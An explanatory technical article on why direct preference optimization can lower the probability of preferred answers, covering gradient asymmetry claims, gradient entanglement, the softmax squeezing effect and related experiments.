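# Why preference training can lower the probability of preferred answers: gradient asymmetry, the squeezing effect and the CHES score

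## What direct preference optimization trains, and the fall in the preferred answer's probability

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model, which means further training a model that has already learned from a large body of text. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has judged one answer better than the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a separate reward model to predict human judgements and then train the language model to earn a high reward from it.

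DPO often makes the preferred answer less probable, though one would expect the opposite. In these cases both answers lose probability, but the rejected one loses more, so the training loss still improves. Much of the research on this fall has traced it to the part of the training that pushes down the rejected answer's probability.

### How a language model scores an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it takes the context, meaning the prompt plus the answer tokens so far, and computes from it a vector of numbers, the hidden embedding. The model also holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary, the token's unembedding, which stays the same whatever the context. The inner product of the hidden embedding and a token's unembedding is that token's logit, a raw score that can be any real number. A function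 named softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

In a vocabulary of three tokens, the softmax function turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because its denominator sums over the whole vocabulary, changing one logit changes every probability, and any probability one token loses goes to the others.

The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. Researchers work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. A log-probability of −100 is ordinary. For example, a 100-token answer has about that log-probability if the model gives each token a probability of about 0.37.

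Before DPO, developers usually run supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of given answers. Its loss is the negative log-probability of the answer, summed over tokens. The gradient of this loss with respect to the logits at one position is the model's predicted distribution minus a vector that has a one at the correct token and zeros elsewhere (Ren and Sutherland, 2025, *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*). A training step therefore raises the correct token's logit and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's current probability. These changes shrink toward zero as the correct token's probability approaches one.

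DPO needs preference pairs. Each consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y+ and a rejected response y−.

### The loss and its gradient

Rafailov and colleagues began with a standard model of human choice, the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a reward r, and that a judge prefers y+ to y− with probability σ(r(y+) − r(y−)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from zero to one. They then took the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback: make the expected reward high, minus a penalty, weighted by a constant β, for drifting away from a fixed reference model π_ref. The model that best meets this goal has a known form,

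π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. The language model can thus serve as its own reward model, and the loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( β log[π(y+|x)/π_ref(y+|x)] − β log[π(y−|x)/π_ref(y−|x)] )

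The reference model is normally the SFT model, which is also the starting point for DPO training. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the usual range for β.

Call the quantity inside the sigmoid the margin, and let a = σ(margin). The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters is then

∇L = −β(1−a) [ ∇log π(y+|x) − ∇log π(y−|x) ]

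Each training step moves the parameters against ∇L. This combines a movement in the direction that raises log π(y+|x) with a movement against the direction that raises log π(y−|x). The second movement is called the negative gradient.

The factor 1−a scales both gradients. It is the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the wrong ordering of the pair, given the language model's implied rewards. At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so the margin is zero and a is one half. As the model separates the pair more than the reference does, a approaches one and the pair has less and less effect on training. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this factor could cause the model to degenerate. But because it scales both gradients equally, it doesn't change their relative size.

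### A loss that depends only on the gap

The reference probabilities are constants, so the loss depends on the model only through the difference log π(y+|x) − log π(y−|x). Adding the same number to both log-probabilities leaves the loss unchanged.

Suppose a pair starts at log-probabilities of −100 for the preferred response and −105 for the rejected one, and training takes them to −120 and −160. The gap grows from 5 to 40. With β = 0.1 and the starting model as reference, the margin goes from 0 to 3.5 and a rises from 0.5 to about 0.97. The DPO loss drops from 0.69 to 0.03, even though the preferred response has become e^20, or nearly 500 million, times less likely.

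*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this outcome likelihood displacement. It occurs when training on a set of preference pairs lowers both the loss and the average of log π(y+|x) over the pairs. A single pair shows displacement if its own log π(y+|x) falls, so a dataset can show displacement overall while some of its preferred responses become more likely. The definition also covers other losses that depend on the same gap. By early 2025, *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) was using the term as the established name.

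When the combined probability of the two answers in a pair falls, the model's other possible answers gain exactly that much probability. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports a measured shift towards answers outside the training data. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, for instance the same refusal in other words, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In their simplest example, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". Log π(y+|x) falls in both cases, and the size of the fall alone does not show how harmful it is.

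### The first reports and their explanations

The fall in the preferred answer's probability was noticed soon after DPO appeared. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) trace the observation to a training log that Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, posted online in 2023. Several 2024 papers then reported the fall and proposed causes.

Pal and colleagues, in the paper that introduced the Smaug models, pointed to similarity between the two answers. According to Feng and colleagues' summary of that finding, DPO has most trouble teaching the preferred response when the edit distance is small, meaning that few insertions, deletions or substitutions turn one answer into the other. This is plausible for two solutions to a sum that differ in one digit, for example, since nearly every token that the loss pushes down in one answer also occurs in the other. However, Razin and colleagues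 later found that edit distance did not predict which pairs lost probability, whereas the CHES score, a similarity measure computed from hidden embeddings, did.

Another explanation is that the fall comes from the SFT done before DPO. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, to summarize Reddit posts. They tracked each answer's implied reward, β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], which is negative when the model gives an answer less probability than the reference model does. With SFT first, the implied rewards of both answers fell while the margin between them grew. Without SFT, the implied rewards showed little trend, and those of the preferred answers stayed above zero.

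Their explanation is algebraic. The average implied reward over answers drawn from the reference model equals −β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reference and the trained model, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The average therefore starts at zero and must become negative as soon as the model changes. Practitioners commonly run SFT on the preferred responses, as Rafailov and colleagues (2023) had recommended when no SFT model exists. The reference model's distribution is then roughly that of the preferred responses, so their average implied reward falls.

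The algebra is sound, but Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, disputed how far it applies. The argument requires the reference model to match the distribution of preferred responses exactly. Many pipelines instead draw both answers from the reference model, in which case the average log-probability of all answers must fall, but that of the preferred ones could still rise. Even after SFT on preferred responses alone, a real model may not reproduce their distribution. The fall is also common when the match is not exact, but Ren and Sutherland found that longer SFT beforehand makes it worse, so the SFT account is probably partly right.

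Tajwar and colleagues suggest that the model's capacity, the number of prompts and the similarity of the two answers together cause the fall in the preferred answer's probability. In a small artificial problem with ten-token answers, a method related to DPO made the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely when there were few prompts, but with more prompts the preferred responses also became less likely. They saw the same contrast in real models. Pythia-1.4B, trained on the AlpacaFarm dataset, gave both answers lower probability after training, while Mistral-7B, trained on UltraFeedback, gave the preferred response higher probability and the rejected one lower. They attribute this difference to Mistral's larger size and to UltraFeedback's pairs, which often match an answer from GPT-4 with one from the weaker GPT-3.5. The two runs differed in model, data and starting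 point, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

As a control in the same experiments, Tajwar and colleagues ran SFT on the preferred responses alone, and the probability of both the preferred and dispreferred responses rose on both datasets. Training on one response evidently also raises the probability of the other, and the DPO runs differ from these in having a negative gradient. DPO still improved the models more than SFT did, as scored by a reward model, even though the probability of the preferred responses fell.

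None of the proposed conditions is necessary. Razin and colleagues produced displacement by training on a single prompt with one-token answers, and they also saw it in models that had skipped SFT. A model is unlikely to run short of capacity when it has only one prompt to learn, and one-token answers share no text that could give them a low edit distance. Prior SFT, many prompts and similar wording may all make the fall worse, but its cause must be present even with one prompt and one-token answers.

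### On-policy and off-policy answers

Preference pairs also differ in where the answers come from. On-policy responses are sampled from the model being trained, while off-policy responses come from people or other models, usually through an existing dataset. Answers sampled from the SFT model are on-policy when DPO begins and become less so with every step. Ren and Sutherland point out that the distinction matters because a model tends to give its own samples fairly high probability, while answers from other sources often have low probability under the model. Pushing an unlikely answer further down also moves probability towards the token that was already the most likely, which they call the squeezing effect.

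Yan and colleagues tested all four combinations on mathematics problems with two sizes of the Baichuan2 model. For on-policy pairs, the model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and GPT-4 chose the best and the worst. For off-policy pairs, they used the dataset's own solution as the preferred response and a solution from another model, Qwen1.5-7B, as the rejected one. GPT-4 then graded the trained models' answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share that scored 5.

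| Training pairs | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Both answers on-policy | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Preferred off-policy, rejected on-policy | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Preferred on-policy, rejected off-policy | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Both answers off-policy | 26.8% | 46.6% |

The pattern is clear for the 13B model, and both runs with off-policy rejected responses made it worse. It is less clear for the 33B model, whose fully off-policy run beat the starting model by two points and came within one point of the fully on-policy run. Because Qwen1.5-7B was a fairly weak model, the experiment also changed the quality of the answers along with their source. Yan and colleagues add that the probability of the rejected response fell most slowly when both answers were on-policy, which fits Ren and Sutherland's account.

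The push against rejected responses nearly vanishes when they are sampled afresh from the current model. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) analyses this case with fixed preferred responses and finds that DPO behaves almost like SFT on the preferred responses. This is plausible because ∇log π(y|x) averages to zero over answers drawn from the model itself, since their probabilities always sum to one. The negative gradients would also average to zero if the weight 1−a were the same for every sample, but it is only roughly constant. What the model can learn in this case depends on how good the preferred responses are.

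## The DPO gradient on preferred and rejected answers

In April 2024, Feng and colleagues gave an early mathematical account of why DPO has trouble teaching preferred answers. They treated the loss as a function of two numbers, one for each answer in the pair, and compared how steeply it changes with each. They concluded that DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers faster than it raises that of preferred ones, and several later papers repeat this. Their algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on the units they chose for the two numbers. Whether the preferred answer loses probability depends on how far the two answers' gradients overlap, which their formula leaves out.

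### Two derivatives and their ratio

Feng and colleagues' two numbers are the ratios of the trained model's probabilities to the reference model's:

x1 = π(y+|x) / π_ref(y+|x)

x2 = π(y−|x) / π_ref(y−|x)

Both equal one at the start of training if the reference is the starting model. The margin inside the DPO loss is β log x1 − β log x2, so the loss for one pair becomes

L = −log[ x1^β / (x1^β + x2^β) ] = −β log x1 + log(x1^β + x2^β)

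Differentiating with respect to x1 gives −β/x1 from the first term and βx1^(β−1)/(x1^β + x2^β) from the second. Over a common denominator the x1^β terms cancel. Only the second term contains x2, so the other derivative is shorter work:

∂L/∂x1 = −β x2^β / [ x1 (x1^β + x2^β) ]

∂L/∂x2 = β x2^(β−1) / (x1^β + x2^β)

The signs are as expected, since the loss falls when x1 rises or x2 falls. The ratio of the first expression's magnitude to the second's is x2/x1.

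If β = 0.1, and the preferred response has half its reference probability (x1 = 0.5) and the rejected one a twentieth (x2 = 0.05), the derivatives of the loss are about −0.089 with respect to x1 and 0.885 with respect to x2. The loss is ten times as steep in x2 as in x1, which Feng and colleagues interpret as DPO suppressing the bad answer ten times as strongly as it teaches the good one. As training continues, x2/x1 moves toward zero, and in their view the model learns what to avoid but gets little guidance on what to write.

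They state that x2/x1 is below one for any preference pair because training pushes x1 above one and x2 below one. This assumes that the preferred answer gains probability, which is in doubt. It is enough to make the weaker assumption that the model separates the pair better than the reference does. The margin equals β log(x1/x2), so x2/x1 equals exp(−margin/β), which is below one whenever the margin is positive. The margin can be positive while both answers lose probability, as in the example.

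### The gradient field and the role of SFT

Feng and colleagues also plotted the two derivatives as arrows over the square of possible x1 and x2 values, with both reference probabilities set to one so that the axes are plain probabilities. Where the preferred response is unlikely and the rejected one likely, the arrows point mostly toward raising the preferred response. Where both are likely, the arrows point toward raising the preferred response and lowering the rejected one, but they are short. Feng and colleagues warn that training may stall there near a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the loss is not at its lowest. Where the rejected response is already unlikely, the arrows mostly point toward lowering it further.

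They use this map to explain why DPO works badly after poor SFT. They argue that a poorly tuned model may start where both answers are unlikely and the gradient does not favour the preferred answer, or where both are likely and progress is slow.

The explanation does not fit real answers well. Their log-probabilities are around −100, so nearly every model starts with both probabilities very close to zero, whether its SFT was good or bad. The saddle point is also doubtful, since neither derivative is zero anywhere that x1 and x2 are positive. Feng and colleagues ran no experiments and left testing their theory to future work.

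### The asymmetry depends on the coordinates

The derivative of the loss with respect to x2 measures how much the loss changes per unit of x2. When x2 is 0.05, adding 0.05 doubles the rejected response's probability. Adding 0.05 to an x1 of 0.5 raises the preferred response's probability by only a tenth. The two steps are the same size in Feng and colleagues' units, but they change the model very differently, so it is not surprising that the loss changes more with the step in x2.

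Now measure in log-probabilities. Multiplying each derivative by its own variable gives the derivative with respect to the logarithm:

∂L/∂log x1 = −β(1−a)

∂L/∂log x2 = +β(1−a)

where a is the sigmoid of the margin, as before. In the example both have size 0.044, since 0.089 × 0.5 and 0.885 × 0.05 are the same number up to rounding. The tenfold asymmetry is gone, though the loss, the pair and the model are unchanged.

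The comparison also depends on whether the derivation uses ratios or plain probabilities. In *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) repeated the derivation with π(y+|x) and π(y−|x) as the variables and obtained the gradient ratio π(y−|x)/π(y+|x). Long answers have low probabilities, so this ratio is usually above one when the preferred response is the longer of the two. Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO then concentrates on raising the preferred response's probability, and they offer this as the reason DPO makes models wordy. Suppose that at the start of training a long preferred response has a log-probability of −150 and a short rejected one has −100. Liu and colleagues' ratio is then e^50 in favour of the preferred response, while Feng and colleagues' ratio for the same pair is exactly one.

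A gradient step changes x1 and x2 only indirectly, by changing the model's parameters. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the parameters is (∂L/∂x1)∇x1 + (∂L/∂x2)∇x2. Since ∇x1 = x1 ∇log π(y+|x), the factor x1 cancels the 1/x1 in ∂L/∂x1, and likewise for x2. The result is the formula from the original DPO paper, with the same weight β(1−a) on both answers.

The two quantities can even move in opposite directions. If x1 stays at 0.5 while x2 drops to 10^−10, Feng and colleagues' derivative with respect to x2 rises to about 97 million, but the weight β(1−a) on the parameter gradient falls from 0.05 at the start of training to about 0.01.

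### The claim in later papers

Several papers reach Feng and colleagues' conclusion by writing the gradient of a log-probability as ∇π/π and pointing to the division by π. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, infer that updates are stronger for answers to which the model already assigns low probability. Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *InfoPO*, claim that the gradient's norm (its length as a vector) becomes extremely large as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. They say that this, together with the tokens the two answers share, lowers the preferred response's probability. *Rethinking DPO* attributes the dominance of the rejected response to the concavity of the logarithm, which is the same observation because the slope of log π is 1/π.

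*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) defines gradient imbalance using the loss's average derivatives with respect to the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. In an example from *AdaDPO* (2026), the preferred response has probability 0.10, the rejected one has probability 0.02, and their reference probabilities are equal. The gradient signal on the rejected response is then five times as strong as on the preferred one. *AdaDPO* distinguishes this imbalance from likelihood displacement, because displacement concerns the size of the two probabilities and imbalance concerns their relative rates of change.

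The 1/π argument is flawed because ∇π shrinks along with π. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so halving π also halves ∇π, all else equal, and the ratio ∇π/π does not diverge as π(y−|x) approaches zero.

Unlikely tokens still have longer gradients than likely ones, but the difference is much milder. If the model gives a token probability p, the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to the logits is the SFT gradient with its sign reversed, and its length lies between 1−p and √2(1−p). The gradient is therefore at most about 0.14 long for a token at probability 0.9 and at least 0.999 long for one at 0.001, a difference of at least a factor of seven. No token's gradient can be longer than √2. An answer's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so long answers also tend to have longer gradients than short ones. Liu and colleagues'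 conclusion about long preferred responses may hold for this reason, even if their ratio doesn't establish it.

The size of the gradient alone can't explain why the preferred answer's probability falls. A large gradient on the rejected answer lowers that answer's probability, but it lowers the preferred answer's probability only if both answers depend on the same parameters in similar ways. Feng and colleagues remark informally that, for very similar answers, the gradient on x2 would partly counteract the one on x1.

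### When one step lowers the preferred answer

Write g+ for ∇log π(y+|x) and g− for ∇log π(y−|x), both taken with respect to the parameters. A step of plain gradient descent with step size η changes the parameters by C(g+ − g−), where C = ηβ(1−a) is positive. For a small step, the change in any log-probability is approximately the inner product of its own gradient with the change in the parameters, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up. This gives

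Δ log π(y+|x) ≈ C( ‖g+‖² − ⟨g+, g−⟩ )

Δ log π(y−|x) ≈ C( ⟨g+, g−⟩ − ‖g−‖² )

where ‖g‖² is the squared norm and ⟨g+, g−⟩ the inner product. The preferred response loses probability exactly when ⟨g+, g−⟩ is larger than ‖g+‖². Subtracting the second line from the first gives C‖g+ − g−‖², which is never negative, so to first order the gap between the two log-probabilities cannot shrink.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, with g+ = (1, 0), g− = (1.5, 1) and C = 1. The inner product of the gradients is 1.5, and their squared norms are 1 and 3.25. The preferred answer's log-probability changes by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the rejected answer's by 1.5 − 3.25 = −1.75. Both answers become less likely, but the gap between their log-probabilities grows by 1.25, so the loss falls.

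The inner product equals ‖g+‖ ‖g−‖ cos φ, where φ is the angle between the gradients, so the condition becomes ‖g−‖ cos φ > ‖g+‖. The rejected response's gradient must be longer than the preferred response's and point in a sufficiently similar direction. If g− were (0, 100) in the example, it would be a hundred times as long as g+ but would not affect the preferred response's rise, because the two gradients share no parameter. If the gradients had equal length, the preferred response could not fall, however similar the answers. The asymmetry that matters is therefore in the gradients with respect to the parameters, where it acts together with their similarity.

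### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) derived these equations in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. They named the effect gradient entanglement because the change in each answer's probability depends on the other answer's gradient. If the inner product exceeds ‖g−‖² instead, both answers become more likely, which is a concern when the rejected answer is unsafe. For the preferred answer to become more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended, the inner product must be smaller than both squared norms.

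Their result covers many other losses that compare two log-probabilities. If a loss gives the preferred response's gradient a weight w+ and the rejected one's a weight w−, the preferred response's log-probability falls when w−⟨g+, g−⟩ exceeds w+‖g+‖². Yuan and colleagues trained models with a range of losses on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, and tracked both log-probabilities on held-out data. Both fell with DPO, but the preferred response's rose with losses that add an extra term for raising it. This agrees with the condition but is a weak test of it, because almost any account of DPO would predict that such a term helps.

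In a small experiment, Yuan and colleagues tested the role of similarity more directly by training GPT-2 small, an old and tiny language model, to label short messages as positive or negative. The true label was the preferred response and the opposite label was the rejected one. They used three datasets that differed only in the wording of the answers. The first used just "Positive" or "Negative", the second added "sentiment" after the label, and the third added "sentiment based on my judgement".

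The preferred response gained probability only when the answers were single words. Its probability fell with the short ending and fell further with the long one. The cosine between the two gradients became negative for single words. For the longer answers, it was positive and increased with the length of the shared ending. In another dataset, where the answers also shared their opening words, the gradients of "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those of the identical tokens were nearly parallel in some positions.

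Yuan and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why identical words after the label do harm. In this model, the two answers differ in a single token in the middle. Before that token, the contexts are the same, so the upward and downward pushes cancel exactly. At the differing token, the preferred response gains. After it, the answers continue with the same tokens in slightly different contexts. Following Pal and colleagues' Smaug paper, Yuan and colleagues assume that these shared tokens are at least as likely after the preferred choice as after the rejected one. If the next shared token has probability 0.9 in the preferred context and 0.6 in the rejected one, the upward push on its logit is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.4. The net change is −0.3 if both pushes act on the same logits. Every further shared token adds another loss, and over a long enough ending these losses outweigh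 the gain at the differing token.

Yuan and colleagues prove that, for single-token answers, the probability of the preferred response must rise when only the model's last layer is trained and the model starts with equal probability on a set of candidate tokens. The equal probabilities are not needed, because when only the last layer is trained, ‖g+‖² − ⟨g+, g−⟩ equals the squared length of the hidden embedding times (1 − p(y+) + p(y−)), which cannot be negative. But Razin and colleagues observed one-token preferred responses losing probability, so in one-token pairs the fall must come from training the layers below, which changes the hidden embedding itself. Razin and colleagues' CHES score restates the condition on gradients in terms of these embeddings.

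In the sentiment experiment, Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected response generally had the longer gradient, as their explanation requires, but that the inner product never exceeded ‖g+‖² in the datasets with shared endings. By their condition, the preferred response's probability should have risen, but it fell. They suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose. The mismatch could also arise because the derivation considers one pair at a time, while training combines many pairs, and in this dataset an answer preferred for one message is rejected for another. Another possible cause is that the derivation assumes plain gradient descent, while the optimizers usually used for language models rescale the update for each parameter separately. The experiment supports the general pattern that more similar gradients go with a larger fall, but it doesn't confirm the exact threshold.

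### The same condition for plain probabilities

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, track how the probabilities themselves change instead of their logarithms. Since a small change in π is π times the change in log π, their Theorem 1 is the pair of equations above with one extra factor in each:

Δπ(y+|x) ≈ C π(y+|x) ( ‖g+‖² − ⟨g+, g−⟩ )

Δπ(y−|x) ≈ C π(y−|x) ( ⟨g+, g−⟩ − ‖g−‖² )

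The extra factors are positive, so the condition for a fall in probability is the same as Yuan and colleagues'. These factors do change how far the probabilities move, and the result conflicts with Feng and colleagues' claim. Suppose the preferred and rejected responses have *AdaDPO*'s probabilities of 0.10 and 0.02, and their gradients have equal length and zero inner product. The preferred response then gains five times as much probability as the rejected one loses, whereas the derivatives with respect to the probabilities had suggested that the rejected response gets five times the signal.

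Jian and colleagues compared the theorem with a DPO run on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, an open model. The preferred response's log-probability rose slowly at first and then declined, while the rejected one's fell throughout. The term ‖g+‖² − ⟨g+, g−⟩ started positive and later turned negative, consistent with the preferred response's rise and decline. This is better evidence for the condition than the sentiment experiment, because the sign of the measured term followed the direction of change within a single run, though it is still only one run on a very small model. The result also suggests that the first steps of a run may not show what happens later, since a preferred response's log-probability can rise at first and then fall as the gradients change.

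Their Corollary 2, which states that a DPO step never shrinks the difference π(y+|x) − π(y−|x), needs correcting. The proof replaces the sum of the two probabilities with a smaller quantity, but that sum is multiplied by the inner product and subtracted, so the inequality reverses whenever the inner product is positive. The two-parameter example is a counterexample. With C = 0.1, the log-probabilities change by −0.05 and −0.175, so probabilities of 0.10 and 0.02 become about 0.0951 and 0.0168. Their ratio grows from 5 to about 5.7, but their difference shrinks from 0.080 to 0.078. The guarantee does hold for the difference in log-probabilities, which the DPO loss depends on.

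None of these equations describes what happens to answers outside the pair. Jian and colleagues tested this on a single prompt, "11 × 12 = ?". They sampled 500 answers from the same Qwen model and used five correct ones as preferred responses and five incorrect ones as rejected, leaving out the model's most likely answer. After DPO, the preferred responses had gained probability on average and the rejected ones had lost it, as intended. The most likely answer also gained probability, although no pair had trained the model toward it.

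## Training a classifier away from an unlikely label

Ren and Sutherland had already described an effect like the one in Jian and colleagues' arithmetic test, and they showed that it occurs even in a softmax classifier with one layer of trainable weights. When training pushes down a label that already has little probability, most of the other labels lose probability too, and the label that was already most likely gains it. This is the squeezing effect. It matters for DPO because a language model chooses each token with the same softmax function, and off-policy rejected answers often contain unlikely tokens.

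### The update

The classifier chooses among V labels the way a language model chooses a token. A feature vector φ, fixed during training, replaces the hidden embedding, and trainable weight vectors, one per label, replace the unembeddings. Softmax again turns the logits z into probabilities p.

Ordinary training on a label y lowers the loss −log p_y. As in SFT, the gradient with respect to the logits is the residual p − e_y, where e_y has a one at y and zeros elsewhere. The gradient for label i's weight vector is the i-th entry of the residual times φ. A step with learning rate η therefore changes that vector by −η(p − e_y)_i φ, and changes label i's logit, which is the vector's inner product with φ, by −η‖φ‖²(p − e_y)_i.

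Training away from y reverses the sign. Write s for the effective step, which is the size of the learning rate times ‖φ‖². The new logits are

z_i + s p_i, for every label i other than y

z_y + s p_y − s, for y itself

So every logit rises in proportion to its own probability, and y's logit then drops by one full step.

The other labels' logits rise because of the softmax denominator. Since log p_y equals z_y minus the logarithm of Σ_j exp(z_j), p_y can fall either because z_y falls or because the sum grows, and the gradient does both. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) explains why the top label rises most, using an example in which training pushes down a label at logit −10 while another label has logit 10. The exponential function is steeper at higher logits, so a small rise in the logit of 10 adds e^20 times as much to the sum as the same rise in the logit of −10. *Beyond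 the Sampled Token* (2025) derives the same proportional rule for reinforcement learning, where a poor reward pushes down the tokens that the model sampled.

Exponentiating the new logits and dividing by their sum gives the new probabilities:

new p_i = p_i exp(s p_i) / N, for i other than y

new p_y = p_y exp(s p_y − s) / N

where N is the sum of all the numerators.

### An example with four labels

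Suppose the labels A, B, C and D have probabilities 0.90, 0.06, 0.039 and 0.001, and the effective step is 1.

| Label | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.955 | 0.886 |
| B | 0.060 | 0.027 | 0.069 |
| C | 0.039 | 0.017 | 0.044 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.00016 | 0.0011 |

When the classifier is trained away from D, the logits of A, B and C rise by 0.9, 0.06 and 0.039, and D's falls by 0.999. D's probability drops by only about 0.0008, because it started at 0.001. A's probability rises by 0.055, about 65 times as much. Nearly all of that gain comes from B and C, whose probabilities each fall by more than half.

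Lowering D's logit by 0.999 and leaving the other logits alone would have taken D's probability to 0.00037 and raised the other three very slightly. The step also raises the other logits, mainly A's, which pushes D's probability down further, to 0.00016, and lowers B's and C's. If B were the preferred answer, a step aimed only at D would have cut the preferred answer's probability by more than half.

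When A is the target, its logit drops by only 0.1. Its probability falls by about 0.014, which goes to B, C and D roughly in proportion to their existing probabilities, so even D gains a little. Most people would probably expect this result from pushing any label down.

### The claims and how far the proofs reach

Ren and Sutherland draw five claims from the update and separate what they guarantee from what they call trends.

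The probability of y always falls. Each label's probability is multiplied by the exponential of its logit change, divided by the normalizer N. The new probabilities must sum to one, so these multipliers average to one when weighted by the old probabilities. The smallest multiplier is therefore below one and the largest is above one. Only y's logit drops, so y has the smallest multiplier and its probability falls.

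By the same argument, the probability of the most likely label other than y must rise, since that label's logit rises most. Ren and Sutherland summarize this guarantee more strongly, saying that the lost probability goes largely to that label. The proof does not show this, and the claim is false when the distribution is flat.

In the flat case, they prove that the other labels share the lost probability evenly. With four labels at 0.25 and an effective step of 1, y falls to 0.109 and each of the others rises to 0.297. The update adds 0.25 to every logit, which has no effect on the softmax, so the probabilities change only because it also subtracts 1 from y's logit.

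For a slightly uneven distribution, they describe a tendency for likely labels to rise and unlikely ones to fall. It is possible to say where the dividing line lies. *F-GRPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, records a standard identity for small changes in logits: a label's probability changes by p_i times the difference between its own logit change and the average logit change, weighted by probability. Here that average is s(Σ_j p_j² − p_y). For a small step, a label other than y rises if its probability is above the cut-off

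Σ_j p_j² − p_y

and falls if it is below. The sum of squares measures how peaked the distribution is. It is 1/V when the distribution is flat and approaches one when a single label holds nearly everything. In the four-label example it is 0.815. With D as the target the cut-off is 0.814, and only A is above it. With A as the target it is −0.085, so every other label rises.

Ren and Sutherland argue that when the distribution is very peaked, with one label other than y holding most of the probability, all the remaining labels fall. Their argument uses an approximation in which the top label dominates the sum N. The cut-off shows that the same result holds for less peaked distributions. If the top label has probability q, the sum of squares exceeds q², while y and any third label together hold at most 1 − q. Once q is above about 0.62, q² is larger than 1 − q, so every label but the top one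 is below the cut-off and loses probability. Language models often make predictions this confident, for instance in the middle of a word or a stock phrase.

The fourth claim is that a less likely y makes the squeezing worse. Ren and Sutherland call this a general trend that their experiments support, but for a fixed starting distribution it follows from the formula. The term for y in N is multiplied by an extra factor of exp(−s), so a likely y makes N much smaller and an unlikely one hardly changes it. A larger N lowers the new probability of every label other than the target. In the example, C's probability ends at 0.044 when A is the target, at 0.0178 when B is, and at 0.0175 when D is.

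The last two figures are almost the same, although B is 60 times as likely as D. Once y has only a small share of the probability, making it even less likely adds little to the squeezing. Ren and Sutherland attribute the harm done by longer SFT partly to rejected answers becoming even less likely and partly to the distribution becoming more peaked. At least in this model, the more peaked distribution explains the harm better.

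A larger learning rate or feature norm increases the effective step s, which amplifies these effects. It also raises the cut-off below which labels lose probability, moving it toward the top label's initial probability. Suppose four labels have probabilities 0.40, 0.35, 0.249 and 0.001, and the last is the target. An effective step of 1 raises the second label slightly, to 0.351. An effective step of 10 lowers it to 0.318 and raises the top label to 0.60. Because the cut-off rises with step size, a label that falls for a small step also falls for any larger step.

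*Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) has since proved one part of the "rich get richer" trend. If the target label is left out and the probabilities of the others are rescaled to sum to one, a single negative update never increases the entropy of the rescaled distribution, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. The entropy stays the same when the other labels are equally likely. With D as the target in the example, the entropy over A, B and C falls from 0.39 to 0.21. The result concerns only relative shares, and it holds even when the probability of every other label rises. With A as the target, D's probability goes up, but its share of the combined probability of B, C and D falls from 1% to 0.95%.

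### Why an unlikely label gets the largest push

The residual's entry for y is p_y − 1, which has size 0.999 for D and 0.1 for A. The update is therefore strongest for the label that least needs lowering. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives the length of the whole residual as √(1 − 2p_y + Σ_j p_j²), which is about 1.35 for D and 0.12 for A.

In ordinary training the residual vanishes as p_y approaches one, so training slows down by itself. With the sign reversed, the residual grows as p_y falls, so this no longer happens. After a second step against D, the probabilities of A, B and D are 0.982, 0.011 and 0.00002. Once A has nearly all the probability, each further step lowers D's log-probability by almost 2 and those of B and C by almost 1, even though training never targeted B or C.

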